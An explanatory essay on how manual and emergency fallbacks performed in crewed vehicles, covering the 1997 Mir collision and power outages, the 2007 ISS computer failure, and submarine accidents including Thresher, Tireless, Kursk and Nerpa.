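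### The collision

The cargo ship that had brought the supplies in April, Progress M-34, struck the station on 25 June.

Progress ships normally docked using Kurs, an automatic system that measured distance and closing speed by radar. Ukraine made the equipment, which rose steeply in price after the Soviet Union broke up. Each flight used up a set because the Progress burned up in the atmosphere at the end. Russia already had a manual backup called TORU, in which a cosmonaut aboard Mir watched pictures from a camera on the Progress and steered the ship with two hand controllers. Crews had used TORU over the last 200 metres. If Kurs failed more than a kilometre out, the flight rules required them to abandon the docking. As NASA's *Spektr of Failure* explains, Russia could no longer afford Kurs, so it tried TORU as a replacement.

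Vasily Tsibliev, who commanded the new crew, made a first attempt with another Progress on 4 March. He took over at 8 km, but no picture appeared on his screen, and he had to steer the ship clear using what he and his crewmates could see through the windows. They guessed that the ship missed by 30 to 200 metres. Ground controllers thought the Kurs radar might have interfered with the picture, so they switched the radar off for the next test, which also meant losing its measurements of distance and speed.

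In June Tsibliev took over at 6 km, with the ship closing at an estimated 6.5 metres a second instead of the planned 5. He had to judge its speed from how quickly the image of Mir grew against a grid on the screen. This was hard because the image grows each second by a fraction roughly equal to the closing speed divided by the distance. At 5 metres a second, that is 0.25% a second from 2 km away and 2% from 250 metres, so the picture hardly changes until the ship is close. The camera was also pointing down at the Earth, and Tsibliev found it difficult to tell Mir from the clouds. Lazutkin and Michael Foale, the NASA astronaut who had replaced Linenger, were ready with hand-held laser rangefinders, but they could not see the Progress from the windows when they needed to measure its distance.

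Tsibliev realised the ship was coming in too fast when it was about 250 metres away, a minute before impact. He braked continuously and tried to steer it past. It hit a solar array on the Spektr module and then the module itself, at about 3 metres a second.

The Joint Commission found no single root cause. Nobody had tried this kind of docking without distance and speed data before, and the planning and safety review were inadequate. The braking engines were weaker than normal, there was fuel for only one attempt, and the crew was out of radio contact with the ground. Tsibliev was also tired, having had two days of rest in four months. Cosmonauts earned bonuses for manual dockings, which NASA's inspector general listed as a possible safety problem.

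Mir had no docking simulator, so Tsibliev could not practise. *Collision in Space* says he had gone four months without training, and the Joint Commission says five and a half. Skill decay from lack of practice may have contributed, but it probably wasn't the main problem. When other cosmonauts tried a similar approach in simulators afterwards, some missed the docking port and some hit the station. The only one who braked successfully did so partly by ignoring the instructions. The trials were somewhat unfair, since many made the Progress harder to control than it had really been.

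Simulations also suggested that the ship would have missed if Tsibliev had made no final manoeuvre. Tsibliev believed that without the braking it would have struck the core module and killed everyone. The simulations are better evidence, because investigators could try different manoeuvres, while Tsibliev gave his view from orbit with very little data. But with a minute to go, he could not have known what the simulations would later suggest.

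Mir's crew heard hissing and felt their ears pop. Lazutkin had watched the Progress hit Spektr, so they knew at once which module to seal, whereas the men on Soyuz 11 had lost their few useful seconds searching for a leak. Mir's crew also had much more time. Foale later said they had about 24 minutes before they would have to be in the Soyuz, while *Collision in Space* gives 28.

The crew could not close the hatch because cables ran through it. Lazutkin and Foale unplugged the power cables and cut the data cables. RussianSpaceWeb's *Mir's close calls* mentions that they struggled briefly to find cutting tools. They then spent about a minute trying to untie a heavy hatch cover, gave up and took a thinner one, which the air pressure pushed into place. Meanwhile the flight director in Moscow, back in radio contact, had the crew release air from spare tanks to slow the fall in pressure. They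 sealed the module about 11 minutes after the impact, with the pressure in the rest of the station at about 690 mmHg. NASA's programme manager, Frank Culbertson, had heard estimates from 8 to 20 minutes, and 20 would have used up most of the margin.

Closing off Spektr cut Mir's generating capacity by 35%, according to the Joint Commission, while Guterl writes that it left the station at half power. Because the crew had unplugged the power cables instead of cutting them, their successors could reuse them. On 22 August two cosmonauts in spacesuits entered the airless module and connected 11 cables to a specially made hatch, according to Spacefacts' *Mir 24*. This restored power from two of the solar arrays and part of a third.

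### Losing power and getting it back

The impact had set Mir spinning, so its remaining solar arrays no longer faced the Sun. The batteries ran down, the main computer shut off and the fans stopped. Mir normally turned itself with gyrodynes, heavy spinning wheels that need electricity but no fuel, and these stopped too. The outage lasted about a day and a half.

With the instruments dead, Foale went to a window, held up a thumb against the stars and estimated how fast the station was turning. The crew radioed the figure to Moscow, and controllers fired Mir's engines to stop the spin, but the fix didn't last. For later corrections, Tsibliev sometimes used the thrusters of the docked Soyuz, which pointed at 45 degrees to the station's main axis and so pushed the station in awkward directions. NASA's *Collision and Recovery* describes how Foale worked out the right pulses by spinning a scale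 model of Mir in the beam of a flashlight, then called instructions to Tsibliev from a window several metres away. The crew also carried batteries from the dark modules to the core module for charging.

Mir lost power again three weeks later. On 17 July, the crew was practising for the repair of Spektr when Lazutkin mistakenly unplugged the cable that carried data from the station's attitude sensor to the main computer. According to Culbertson, the computer received a signal that nobody had programmed it to handle and stopped controlling the station. The backup was slow to take over, and its estimate of the station's orientation was about 45 degrees off, which left the solar arrays badly aimed. Another backup, which used the Earth's magnetic field, needed a couple of orbits to settle, and by then the batteries were too low. The station lost power about five orbits, or seven and a half hours,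 after Lazutkin unplugged the cable.

The crew shut down the Elektron and Vozdukh to save electricity. A recent Progress had brought plenty of oxygen, and they had enough lithium hydroxide for 25 days, as long as one fan could run. Tsibliev again used the Soyuz to turn the station towards the Sun. The capsule held about 495 kg of fuel and needed 200 kg to return to Earth, which left enough for roughly 15 to 20 manoeuvres at 15 to 20 kg each. Vozdukh was running again the next day.

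The July outage also exposed a weakness in the Soyuz, the crew's refuge. According to NASA, the crew discovered that they could not switch on the capsule's power unless the station's power was working. This mattered because a power failure was one of the events most likely to make them want to leave. They evidently found a way around the problem, since Culbertson describes them steering and talking to the ground from the capsule during the same outage.

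The computer kept failing after a new crew took over in August. MIT's *Mir Mishaps 1997-1998* (1998) lists failures on 18 August, 8 September and 22 September, and both oxygen generators stopped for a few hours on 25 August. The 18 August failure came as a Progress was about to dock. Mir drifted out of position, and Kurs shut down with the ship about 60 metres away. The new commander, Anatoly Solovyev, used TORU to dock it by hand, even though the picture dropped out briefly.

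### Did manual control save Mir or endanger it?

The crew saved the station. No one on the ground could have sealed Spektr, and Mir would have lost its air if the crew had simply left. Their repairs may not have saved their own lives, because they had more than 20 minutes to reach the Soyuz after the collision and far longer in the power failures. During the fire, half the people aboard could not have left. But their masks and the candle running out of fuel probably protected them more than the extinguishers did, although NASA thinks Korzun's spraying prevented serious damage.

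The candle fire only partly supports the opposite view, that hand-operated equipment and procedures caused both of the year's worst accidents. Lazutkin seems to have done nothing wrong, and an automatic igniter would presumably have set off the same contaminated candle. The hazard came from storing oxygen in a solid that can start a fire, but the candles also supplied the crew when both Elektrons broke down. Other equipment could also foul the air. In February 1998 a valve on an air purifier opened before the device had cooled, which burned its seals and pushed carbon monoxide above 400 parts per million.

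The criticism applies better to the collision, since Tsibliev was flying the Progress by hand when it hit Mir. But TORU's results depended heavily on how the crews used it.

| Docking attempt in 1997 | Distance at takeover | Kurs radar | Picture | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 March | 8 km | On | None | Missed the station |
| 25 June | 6 km | Off | Hard to read against clouds | Hit the station |
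| 18 August | About 60 m | Worked until takeover | Brief dropout | Docked |

Three attempts are not many, and Solovyev may have been more skilled or better rested. But the pattern matches the earlier experience with TORU, which had worked as a backup at short range. It failed when Moscow tried to make it the main system and took away the measurements the operator needed.

Harlan, a NASA safety official whom Oberg quotes, attributed the surprises on Mir to a failure of management and hazard assessment. That describes the June test well. But the manual backup also contributed, because having it made it tempting to save money on the main system. Without TORU, Russia would have had to keep paying for Kurs or develop another automatic system.

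The Joint Commission accepted the continued use of TORU for manual control close to the station, but wanted crews to have a laser rangefinder, a display of distance and closing speed, and a simulator on board. It advised against any more long-range manual approaches without distance and speed measurements, except in an emergency. The Russian segment of the International Space Station still keeps oxygen candles, with extra safety measures, to back up its Elektrons and to supply larger crews.

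## The International Space Station's computer failure of June 2007

When Mir's main computer failed, its crew took over by hand. The International Space Station depends far more on computers. In June 2007, all six main computers in its Russian segment stopped. Nobody was hurt, and two cosmonauts got four of the six running again within about two and a half days. Engineers had installed the computers in groups of three so that the station could survive the loss of one or even two, but a single fault shut down all six.

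### Who runs the station

Astronauts on early spacecraft worked most of the equipment with switches and dials. On the station, computers control almost everything and people on the ground send most of the commands, which leaves the crew free for research. Dempsey's *The International Space Station* (2018), a book by NASA's flight directors, traces a command to open a valve from the ground, through a relay satellite and down through three layers of onboard computers. Confirmation has to come back within seconds.

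One flight controller in Houston, known by the acronym ETHOS, monitors the oxygen, carbon dioxide and water. The water needs checking several times a day. People drink and sweat at different rates, and the American oxygen generator also uses water, so forecasts are unreliable beyond three days. The crew can send commands from laptops, but their main life-support jobs are making repairs and responding to emergencies.

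*From ISS to the Moon, Mars and Beyond* (Sanchez and Voss, 2005) explains that most equipment in the American segment cannot run without working computers, and even the lights need a computer command. Equipment in the Russian segment is simpler. It breaks down often and sends less data to the ground, but the crew can usually fix it. The two segments' life-support systems therefore differ, and each served as a backup for the other at times after the loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003 cut off most deliveries.

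The Russian segment still needed computers to coordinate its equipment. Its main module, Zvezda, had three central computers, which ran the segment's systems, and three terminal computers, which handled navigation and steering. The European Space Agency had supplied all six. The three computers in each set ran at the same time and compared results. If one computer's result differed from the other two, the set excluded that computer and kept running. A set could work with only one computer left.

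### What stopped and what took over

The shuttle Atlantis was docked at the time, and its crew was installing a new section of the station's frame that carried two large solar arrays. On 12 June, a fault in the Russian navigation computers set off a string of errors, including a false fire alarm. The next day all six computers failed. A full restart had usually cleared earlier faults, but this time the system could not restart, according to Malik's *NASA: Space Station Computer Crash May Extend Shuttle Mission* (2007).

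The shutdown stopped the Elektron oxygen generator and Zvezda's cooling system, and left the Russian thrusters without control. The lights, fans and toilet kept working.

| What the station needed | What took over | How long it could last |
|---|---|---|
| Oxygen | Stored supplies | About six months for three people |
| Holding its attitude | American gyroscopes | Until a large disturbance, such as a shuttle undocking |
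| Resetting the gyroscopes | Thrusters on Atlantis | Until Atlantis left, due on 19 June |
| A way out | Soyuz capsule | As long as the capsule stayed usable |

SpaceNews reported that the station had enough oxygen for ten people for 56 days when Atlantis launched. Mike Suffredini, who managed the station programme for NASA, told reporters that the Elektron needed computer control. Bill Gerstenmaier, another senior NASA official, said that the crew could run it by hand, as Space.com reported in *Space Station Computer Fix Will 'Take Time,' NASA Says*. The disagreement hardly mattered because the station had so much oxygen in reserve.

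Carbon dioxide would have become a problem sooner. The failed computers controlled the Russian scrubber, but the American segment had its own, with lithium hydroxide as a backup. Sanchez and Voss give the station's volume at about this stage of construction as roughly 425 cubic metres. In that volume, with the fans on and no scrubbing, three people would have taken a little over four days to raise the carbon dioxide from 0.3% to 2%. The ten people aboard during the shuttle's visit would have taken about 31 hours, less time than the outage lasted, though the shuttle also had equipment for cleaning the air.

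Controlling the station's attitude was the most urgent problem. The American segment has four gyroscopes, each with a 98 kg steel wheel spinning at 6,600 revolutions a minute. Motors tilt the wheels, and the station turns slightly in response. Dempsey compares the effect to one person pushing on the end of the station's frame. This is normally enough to resist the drag of the thin upper atmosphere and the uneven pull of gravity, but the wheels' axes gradually line up as the gyroscopes absorb these forces. Once the axes line up completely, the gyroscopes are saturated and can no longer hold the station steady. Thrusters then have to push on the station while the wheels move back out of alignment.

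American software calculates the push needed and sends the Russian terminal computers a request to fire the thrusters. The gyroscopes therefore could not keep working for long without the Russian computers, even though gyroscopes and thrusters work on different principles. Atlantis could use its own thrusters instead, but NASA expected the gyroscopes to saturate when the shuttle left, which gave engineers six days from the shutdown to find a solution. The shuttle's crew switched off lights and laptops to save enough power for an extra day or so, and engineers studied whether the thrusters on the docked Soyuz and two Progress cargo ships could do the job.

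The crew also kept open the option of leaving. In the first days, the Russians regularly checked the figures Moscow had sent up for an emergency landing in the Soyuz, according to a radio listener's log, SpaceRef's *Summary of communications from the Russian segment of the ISS* (2007).

### The search for the fault

The new solar arrays were the first suspected cause. Astronauts had connected the new section about a minute before the first failure, a NASA official explained in Spaceflight's *Legacy of ISS Computer Crisis* (2008). American circuits are grounded to the station's structure and Russian ones are not, so adding a large piece of metal that moves through the Earth's magnetic field could plausibly have changed the voltage between them. Astronauts checked the power lines for interference and disconnected the feed from the new arrays to the Russian modules, but found nothing badly wrong.

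Engineers also suspected that a power-monitoring unit was sending false commands to the computers. The station's commander, Fyodor Yurchikhin, and flight engineer Oleg Kotov used jumper cables to bypass it. On the afternoon of 15 June, Houston time, two computers in each set started up and stayed on. Suffredini called the fix "a very simple shunt" (Malik, *Tense Day Ends in Some Relief for Space Station*, 2007), but Yurchikhin said later that the crew had needed to know where to put it. He described himself and Kotov as the last link in a long chain of specialists, and recalled three days without sleep.

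The bypass worked before anyone knew why, and it was risky. The monitoring unit was there to switch the computers off if a dangerous surge came down the power line. On 18 June, Anatoly Perminov, the head of the Russian space agency, was still publicly blaming a surge from the American arrays. If he had been right, the jumper cables would have removed the computers' protection against the kind of surge that had stopped them.

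Finding the actual cause took several more weeks. NASA's *International Space Station Status Report* (2007) records that in late June Kotov spent about two hours checking electrical resistance with a multimeter. The voltages looked normal except at one relay. In early July, the cosmonauts inspected and photographed the connectors and found corrosion on one and discolouration on another, according to a NASA report circulated by AMSAT (2007).

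James Oberg, a writer who had spent 22 years in NASA mission control, obtained the agency's internal reports. In IEEE Spectrum's *Space Station* (2007), he writes that the cosmonauts found by sight and touch a problem their instruments had missed, which was that the connector pins on the cable from the monitoring unit were wet and corroded. A malfunctioning dehumidifier nearby had released a burst of moisture each time it switched on and off. It also blew cold air over the cables, sometimes cooling them enough for water to condense.

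A Progress cargo ship brought new computers and cables in August. When the cosmonauts removed the old unit, they found mould and cold water behind it. One of the new cables was about 40 cm too short, so they checked the old cable for corrosion and left it in place. They made a barrier against the cold from a spare reference book and grey tape, removed the jumper cables and closed the panels about two months after the failure.

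### How one wire stopped three computers

The monitoring unit could send a "power off" command to all three computers in a set through a single line. Corrosion short-circuited that line, which had the same effect as a real command, and the computers lost power. They could not restart normally while the short remained. The jumper cables held the command line in its inactive state, so the false command no longer reached the computers.

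Voting gave no protection, because none of the computers was running. They had not even malfunctioned. They had obeyed a command to switch off.

A simple calculation shows how much a shared line can matter. Suppose that each computer has a 1% chance of failing during some period, independently of the others, and that a short in the shared line has a 0.1% chance of stopping them all. If p is the chance of one computer failing, q the chance of a short and n the number of computers, the chance of losing them all is

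P = q + (1 − q) × pⁿ

| Computers | Chance of losing all, separate lines | Chance of losing all, shared line |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1.1% |
| 2 | 0.01% | 0.11% |
| 3 | 0.0001% | 0.1% |
| 4 | 0.000001% | 0.1% |

These probabilities are invented, but the pattern holds for any small values. With separate lines, each extra computer makes a total failure a hundred times less likely, while with a shared line, the third computer barely reduces the risk and the fourth reduces it even less. Giving each computer its own power-off line would have helped much more, though the designers would also have had to keep water off all the connectors, since condensation could corrode three lines as easily as one.

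The American computers had suffered their own common-mode failure in April 2001. Three computers at the top of the American system shared the work differently, with one in charge, a second ready to take over and a third on standby. The first two exchanged data so that a handover would go smoothly. The third did not receive this data, in case a software error spread with it. But all three had the same kind of spinning hard disk, and damage to the disk surfaces disabled all three computers.

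Ground controllers regained control through a small program in another module's computers. Sanchez and Voss describe the program as a "backdoor" that could be used once. The repair also needed disks of the same design from other computers on the station. In the meantime, the Russian segment kept the station under control, much as the American gyroscopes did in 2007. A shuttle happened to be docked both times, providing radio contact in 2001 and thrusters in 2007.

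A fault in a shared design can also affect other vehicles. The European Space Agency was about to launch a cargo ship with computers identical to those in Zvezda, and its Columbus laboratory had similar ones. ESA's *International Space Station* (2007) reports that the agency set up an investigation partly to find out whether either craft needed changes before launch.

### Would it have been fatal on the way to Mars?

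Oberg argued that the same failure on a flight to Mars would probably have killed the crew, and that only the station's closeness to Earth had saved it. Satellite Today's *Space Station Suffers Lengthy Computer Woes* (2007) quoted Suffredini as saying during the failure, "The crew is absolutely not at risk." Both could be right, because the station's crew had months of oxygen and a capsule that could take them home, while a crew on the way to Mars would have no such way back.

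Suffredini's assurance also covered only the crew's lives. Yurchikhin called the situation critical and said the mission would have had to end if the computers had stayed down. Leaving the station empty could have endangered it. Brumfiel (2007), in *Space station computer crash a mystery*, cites studies that gave an empty station a 50% chance of destruction within a year, though Suffredini said that nobody at NASA thought the station was at risk of being lost. If the fault had outlasted the shuttle's visit, the thrusters on the Soyuz and Progress ships might have been enough to steer the station, as Mir's crew had done with a Soyuz ten years earlier. Brumfiel's claim that the crew would have had to leave is therefore too definite.

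For a Mars crew, the most encouraging part of the episode is that the repair on 15 June needed no delivery from Earth. The jumper cables were already in orbit, and the replacement computers arrived only in August. The crew did need help from the ground, including from specialists in Moscow, Houston and Bremen, where the manufacturer was testing spare computers. Radio signals can take about 20 minutes to travel between Earth and Mars, which would slow this kind of help but not rule it out. The repair took about two and a half days. In a ship with as much air as the station had, three people without a scrubber would have over four days before carbon dioxide reached 2%.

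The cosmonauts also had to be able to reach the wiring. They could open the panels, attach cables to the connectors and override a safety device designed to act automatically. If the units had been sealed, or the protective circuit built into the computer, the crew might have diagnosed the fault but been unable to fix it.

The risk of losing steering is the strongest reason to take Oberg's warning seriously. A ship that cannot point its solar arrays at the Sun may lose power, as Mir did, and if it cannot point its antenna at Earth, it may also lose contact with the engineers advising it. A ship in deep space would probably drift more slowly than Mir, because it would face no air drag and much weaker gravitational forces. But it would have no visiting shuttle to steady it, and no second segment with its own gyroscopes unless the designers had included one.

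The jumper cables would not have been a lasting fix either, because they left the computers unprotected against real surges and the dehumidifier would have kept wetting the connectors. A Mars crew would have had to trace the moisture themselves and either carry spare computers or manage for months with two of the three.

Oberg's "probably" is therefore reasonable for a ship that relies on one such group of computers for both steering and power, but too pessimistic for one with a separate way to keep its solar arrays and antenna pointed while the crew works on the wiring.

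## Submarines: emergency surfacing, stored oxygen and small crews

A submarine is usually within a few hundred metres of the surface, where the crew can open a hatch to fresh air and other ships can help. Some of its manual fallbacks are meant to bring it to the surface, and others to keep people breathing until it surfaces or rescuers arrive. Both kinds have failed when crews needed them, and some of the emergency equipment has killed people.

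### Air, ballast and control surfaces

A nuclear submarine makes oxygen much as a space station does, by splitting water with electricity. The Ministry of Defence's *MoD publishes HMS Tireless board of inquiry* (2008) explains that British boats normally use electrolysers for this and can burn oxygen candles when the electrolysers are unavailable. Very cold seawater makes electrolysers less reliable, so crews are more likely to need candles under the Arctic ice, where surfacing is also hardest.

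Most nuclear submarines remove carbon dioxide with a liquid that absorbs the gas when cool and releases it when heated, so that pumps can send it overboard. If this scrubber stopped on a boat with 130 people and 2,500 cubic metres of air, carbon dioxide would rise from 0.3% to 2% in about 14 hours. The crew could slow the rise without power by hanging curtains of lithium hydroxide or spreading out soda lime, another absorbent.

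Smoke and toxic gas leave much less time. On American boats, people put on masks with hoses that plug into compressed-air outlets along the passageways. To move, a wearer takes a breath, unplugs the hose and walks to the next outlet.

A submerged submarine weighs about as much as the water it displaces. It changes depth mainly by driving forward and tilting its planes, control surfaces that work like an aircraft's elevators. Hydraulic rams move the planes, and crews can usually work backup valves by hand if the normal controls fail. But planes give lift only while the boat is moving, and a stern plane that jams at high speed can drive the boat too deep.

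The other way up is an emergency ballast blow. Someone opens valves that send compressed air into the ballast tanks, which pushes out seawater and makes the boat lighter. The air needed to push out each cubic metre of water rises with depth, from about 4 cubic metres (measured at surface pressure) at 30 metres to about 41 at 400 metres.

### Thresher's failed blow

USS Thresher, an American nuclear submarine, sank on 10 April 1963 during a test dive off New England, killing all 129 people aboard. In an opinion quoted by the Naval Submarine League, a naval Court of Inquiry concluded that the loss probably began with a leak in the engine room through a hole two to five inches across. An electrical fault then shut down the reactor.

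Thresher was near its test depth of about 400 metres. At that depth, seawater would pour through a two-inch hole at roughly 7 tonnes a minute and through a five-inch hole at about 40, if nothing in the pipe slowed it. Without the reactor, the boat could not drive itself upwards, and its pumps were too weak at that depth to remove much water, so the crew had to blow the ballast tanks to surface.

In one of their last messages to the escort ship, Thresher's crew reported that they were attempting to blow. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Unraveling the Thresher's Story* (2017) describes the Court's theory of what went wrong. The air pipes contained strainers to keep dirt out of delicate valves. The crew probably started a blow, stopped it as the boat began to rise, and then had to start again. Moisture in the pipes made the strainers collapse and block the air.

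The moisture mattered because compressed air cools sharply when it expands through a narrow opening, and the water in it can freeze. According to the U.S. Navy, nobody had required the air to be dry or tried a full blow from test depth on this new class. The U.S. Naval Institute reports that earlier tests, in shallow water, had lasted only a few seconds, which was too short for much ice to form.

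After the sinking, the Court ordered a longer test on a sister submarine, Tinosa, at the pier. The Court reported that ice blocked and ruptured the strainers in about 30 seconds. But Zack Pate, the officer who supervised the test, later recalled that the air stopped and started every few seconds for six minutes and delivered a tenth of the planned effect, according to the U.S. Naval Institute. On either account, the system could fail during a single continuous blow, so Thresher might have been lost even if its crew had never paused the blow.

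*Why the USS Thresher (SSN 593) Was Lost* disputes that the boat flooded at test depth. It argues that Thresher was already too heavy, lost reactor power and could not blow its tanks because the air lines froze, and that it then sank for about nine minutes before the hull collapsed at around 730 metres. The Navy still says the evidence cannot settle the cause. But both accounts, with or without flooding, include the loss of propulsion and the frozen air system, so the failure of the fallback is better established than the leak that may have made the fallback necessary.

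The crew would have had little time to stop a leak by hand. According to the Naval Submarine League, recordings from SOSUS, the Navy's network of underwater microphones, showed that Thresher passed its crush depth, where the hull was expected to fail, about six minutes after the reactor shut down. Time reported that in an earlier dockside drill, the crew had taken 20 minutes to find the valve that would stop a simulated leak, because the overhaul had moved so many valves. The crew could not close all the seawater valves remotely and had to unbolt deck tiles to reach some emergency equipment.

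Designers had not meant the ballast blow to replace the reactor. The U.S. Naval Institute reports that computer studies of how a boat could recover from 400 metres were finished only a year after Thresher entered the shipyard for its last overhaul. The studies showed that the boat carried too little compressed air and released it too slowly.

### SUBSAFE and the record since

The Navy responded with the Submarine Safety Program, or SUBSAFE, and with changes to training and operating practice. SUBSAFE covers the hull, the pipes and fittings that hold back the sea, and the equipment a crew needs to recover from flooding. Builders and repairers must keep evidence that each critical part is made of the right material, that the work was done properly and that the part passed its tests. The Navy uses this evidence to certify each boat, and audits the boat throughout its service. Engineers also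 improved the welding and made the ballast blow more effective, according to CBS News.

By its usual count, the Navy lost 16 submarines to non-combat causes between 1915 and 1963, about one every three years. Since then it has lost one, USS Scorpion in 1968, which was not SUBSAFE-certified, and no certified submarine has sunk.

Some of the improvement would probably have happened anyway, because many of the earlier boats were small and primitive, and later crews had better navigation and training. But a long run without a loss in a large fleet of deep-diving submarines is strong evidence that the programme helped. In 2005, USS San Francisco, a certified boat, hit an undersea mountain at high speed, which killed one sailor and tore open its forward ballast tanks. The crew blew the tanks, a fallback that Thresher lacked, and reached the surface.

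Surfacing does not always save a crew, and a submarine's air system can itself be a hazard. On the Soviet submarine Komsomolets in 1989, a high-pressure air line to the ballast tanks burst in the aftmost compartment. Oil sprayed onto a hot surface and caught fire in the oxygen-rich air, according to the CIA's *The Komsomolets Disaster*. The boat surfaced but sank hours later. Forty-two men died, most of them in or near the freezing water.

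### The oxygen candle on HMS Tireless

In March 2007, an oxygen candle exploded on the British submarine HMS Tireless under the Arctic ice, killing two sailors, Paul McCann and Anthony Huntrod, during a routine drill. A third man was injured, and the submarine surfaced through the ice. The Board of Inquiry said that the consequences might have been much worse without the injured man's "outstanding efforts" (quoted in Parliament by Lewis, *HMS Tireless Fatal Accident*).

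The candle, a SCOG26, was a steel canister containing sodium chlorate and iron powder. A sailor struck a pin with the palm to fire a small cartridge, which lit the mixture. The candle should have released about 2,600 litres of oxygen over an hour, enough for one person for four days or a crew of 130 for about 45 minutes.

The Board could not determine exactly why it exploded, but thought the most likely cause was oil inside the canister, perhaps made worse by cracks in the block. Oil is a fuel and can form an explosive when mixed with chlorate. NASA was considering a nearly identical candle for spacecraft, so its *Investigation, Analysis, and Testing of Self-contained Oxygen Generators* (2008) tested this explanation. NASA engineers added oil to candles and lit them remotely.

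| Oil added | Condition of the candle | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 25 ml | Cracked | A little hot material came out |
| 50 ml | Cracked, vents partly blocked | Canister burst in under a second, with a fireball |
| 100 ml | Cracked, six tests | Varied, with one explosion closely matching the accident |
| 100 ml | No known cracks | Flames and vapour |
| 400 and 600 ml | No known cracks | Violent failure with a large fireball |

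Results varied even among similar candles, but the tests showed that a few spoonfuls of oil could cause an explosion like the one on Tireless. The canister had pressure-relief valves, but they could not release the gas fast enough. NASA concluded that the men would have had no time to recognise the danger and react. The tests cannot prove that the Tireless candle contained oil, though NASA found no other credible source for so much energy.

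Oil could have got in through the seal on top. NASA's engineers thought changes in air pressure might damage the seal and draw liquid past it. Oil is common on submarines, and the Board thought the contamination had most likely happened on board, though it might have happened in storage ashore.

The Ministry had introduced this candle partly because it seemed safer. *Written ministerial statement* (Ainsworth, 2008) said that officials had judged it a substantial improvement on the older Mark V candle. But the Board later found failures in the candles' manufacture, transport and storage, and a lack of understanding within the Ministry, The Independent reported. A separate investigation called the Ministry's risk assessment "flawed", according to News Sniffer's *MoD 'complacent' about tank risk*. *MoD's 'complacency' led to sub deaths* (Booler, 2009) reported that the coroner also blamed systematic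 failures for the contamination and damage.

The Navy restricted the candles to emergencies and tightened its rules for checking and storing them. The restriction spared crews the risk of lighting candles in drills, but left them with less practice using real ones. NASA still judged clean candles safe, but recommended canisters that cannot hold high pressure, so that a contaminated candle would be less likely to explode. Such canisters reduce the danger even when a storeroom fails to keep a candle clean, which was the weakness the British inquiries found.

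### The survivors on the Kursk

The Russian submarine Kursk sank in only 108 metres of water on 12 August 2000, after a torpedo exploded in its tube. A much larger explosion followed just over two minutes later, according to Interfax's *Kursk submarine investigation officially closed (Part 2)*. All 118 people aboard died, but 23 of them had reached the ninth compartment, at the stern, and waited there for rescue.

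Russian submarines carried emergency plates of potassium superoxide, which absorb carbon dioxide and release oxygen without power or a flame:

4KO₂ + 2CO₂ → 2K₂CO₃ + 3O₂

This makes the plates useful in a sealed compartment, but they react violently with liquid water and can ignite oil. Russian investigators concluded that plates touched oil in the flooding compartment and started a flash fire. The fire killed some of the survivors, used up oxygen and filled the compartment with carbon monoxide, which killed the rest.

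The physical evidence fits this account but does not prove every step. Prosecutor General Vladimir Ustinov, who led the official investigation, said that fire had spread through every compartment except the reactor's (Khabarov, 2001). He also compared two notes that one sailor wrote an hour and a half apart. The handwriting was steady in the first, but in the second the sailor was struggling to write. Ustinov took this as confirmation that water and carbon monoxide were entering the compartment, according to The Moscow Times' *Ustinov Inspects Hell Inside Kursk*. Darkness, cold or injury could also explain the handwriting.

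The men's survival time matters because rescue was slow. The official investigation concluded that they died within about eight hours, while some navy officials had suggested they lived for at least three days, according to The National Interest's *A Russian Nuclear Submarine Sank*. Russian mini-submarines spent a week trying to attach to the escape hatch, which Norwegian divers then opened within hours.

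Accepting foreign help sooner might have saved some of the men if they lived for three days, but almost certainly not if they all died within eight hours. The shorter estimate seems more likely, given the fire and the poisoned air, but it also suited a government facing criticism over the rescue. The fleet's commander claimed that his ships found the wreck three and a half hours after the submarine failed to make contact. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *The Kursk Accident* describes this claim as part of an effort to persuade Russians that the navy had acted promptly.

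The men on the Kursk faced a harder problem than the crew of Tireless because they had to handle a reactive chemical in a dark compartment that was taking on water and oil. People are most likely to need the chemical in such conditions, and least able to use it safely. The fire on Mir in 1997 also started in emergency oxygen equipment, but that crew had lighting and working masks and extinguishers.

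### The fire-suppression gas on K-152 Nerpa

On 8 November 2008, the Russian nuclear submarine Nerpa was on sea trials in the Sea of Japan when its fire-suppression system filled forward compartments with freon gas, although there was no fire. Twenty people died and at least 21 were injured.

The gas suffocated them, according to RIA Novosti's *Jury Clears Two Men in Nerpa Submarine Disaster Retrial* (2013). Russian press reports later suggested that the system contained a mixture with a toxic solvent, which might have made it deadlier than ordinary freon. Digges (2008) reported for the environmental group Bellona that the boat carried 208 people, nearly three times its usual crew of 73, and that most were civilians from the shipyard. Breathing masks help only if people can find and fit them before losing consciousness, which was probably harder for visitors in a packed compartment.

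Officials first suggested an equipment fault. The Christian Science Monitor's *Russian sub accident points to Navy's shortcomings* quoted a navy statement that the system "went off unsanctioned". Within days, investigators blamed a crew member, Dmitry Grobov. A source told the newspaper Kommersant that Grobov had entered a false temperature for the living quarters, which made the system respond as if there were a fire. Digges noted that this explanation left many of the survivors' questions unanswered.

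Prosecutors charged Grobov with negligence and the captain, Dmitry Lavrentyev, with failing to train the crew properly. A jury acquitted both in 2011. Russia's Supreme Court overturned the verdict the next year, but a second jury acquitted them in April 2013, according to The Moscow Times' *Sailors Cleared in Nerpa Submarine Disaster* (2013).

The acquittals weaken the case against Grobov but do not establish that the equipment malfunctioned, because the two juries decided only that the prosecution had not proved the men guilty. Both explanations nevertheless point to the same weakness in the design. If the Kommersant account is right, one wrong number released a suffocating gas into occupied compartments. If the equipment was at fault, the gas came out without any human decision. Requiring a second person to confirm the release might have prevented an accident caused by a wrong number, but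 it would have delayed the gas release in a real fire. If the equipment was at fault, the requirement would have helped only if the faulty equipment could not bypass it.

### Project 705 and the crew of thirty

A large crew gives a submarine more people to fight fires and floods, but it also needs more bunks, food and air. In the late 1950s, Soviet designers in Leningrad proposed a small, very fast submarine that would use automation to do without most of the usual crew. The Soviets called it Project 705, and NATO called it the Alfa class.

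Designers first planned a crew of 12 for the Alfa-class submarine. According to the Naval Submarine League's *Alfa Class*, they raised this to 18 after reassessing the workload, and the first boat had 27. Experience on its trials led the navy to add three warrant officers to make inspection rounds and a petty officer for the torpedo room, bringing the crew to 31. The torpedoes loaded automatically, but the petty officer could step in if the machinery failed. According to Antonov's *Submarine of the St. Petersburg Malachite Bureau*, the final crew was still about two-thirds smaller than on the first Soviet nuclear submarines.

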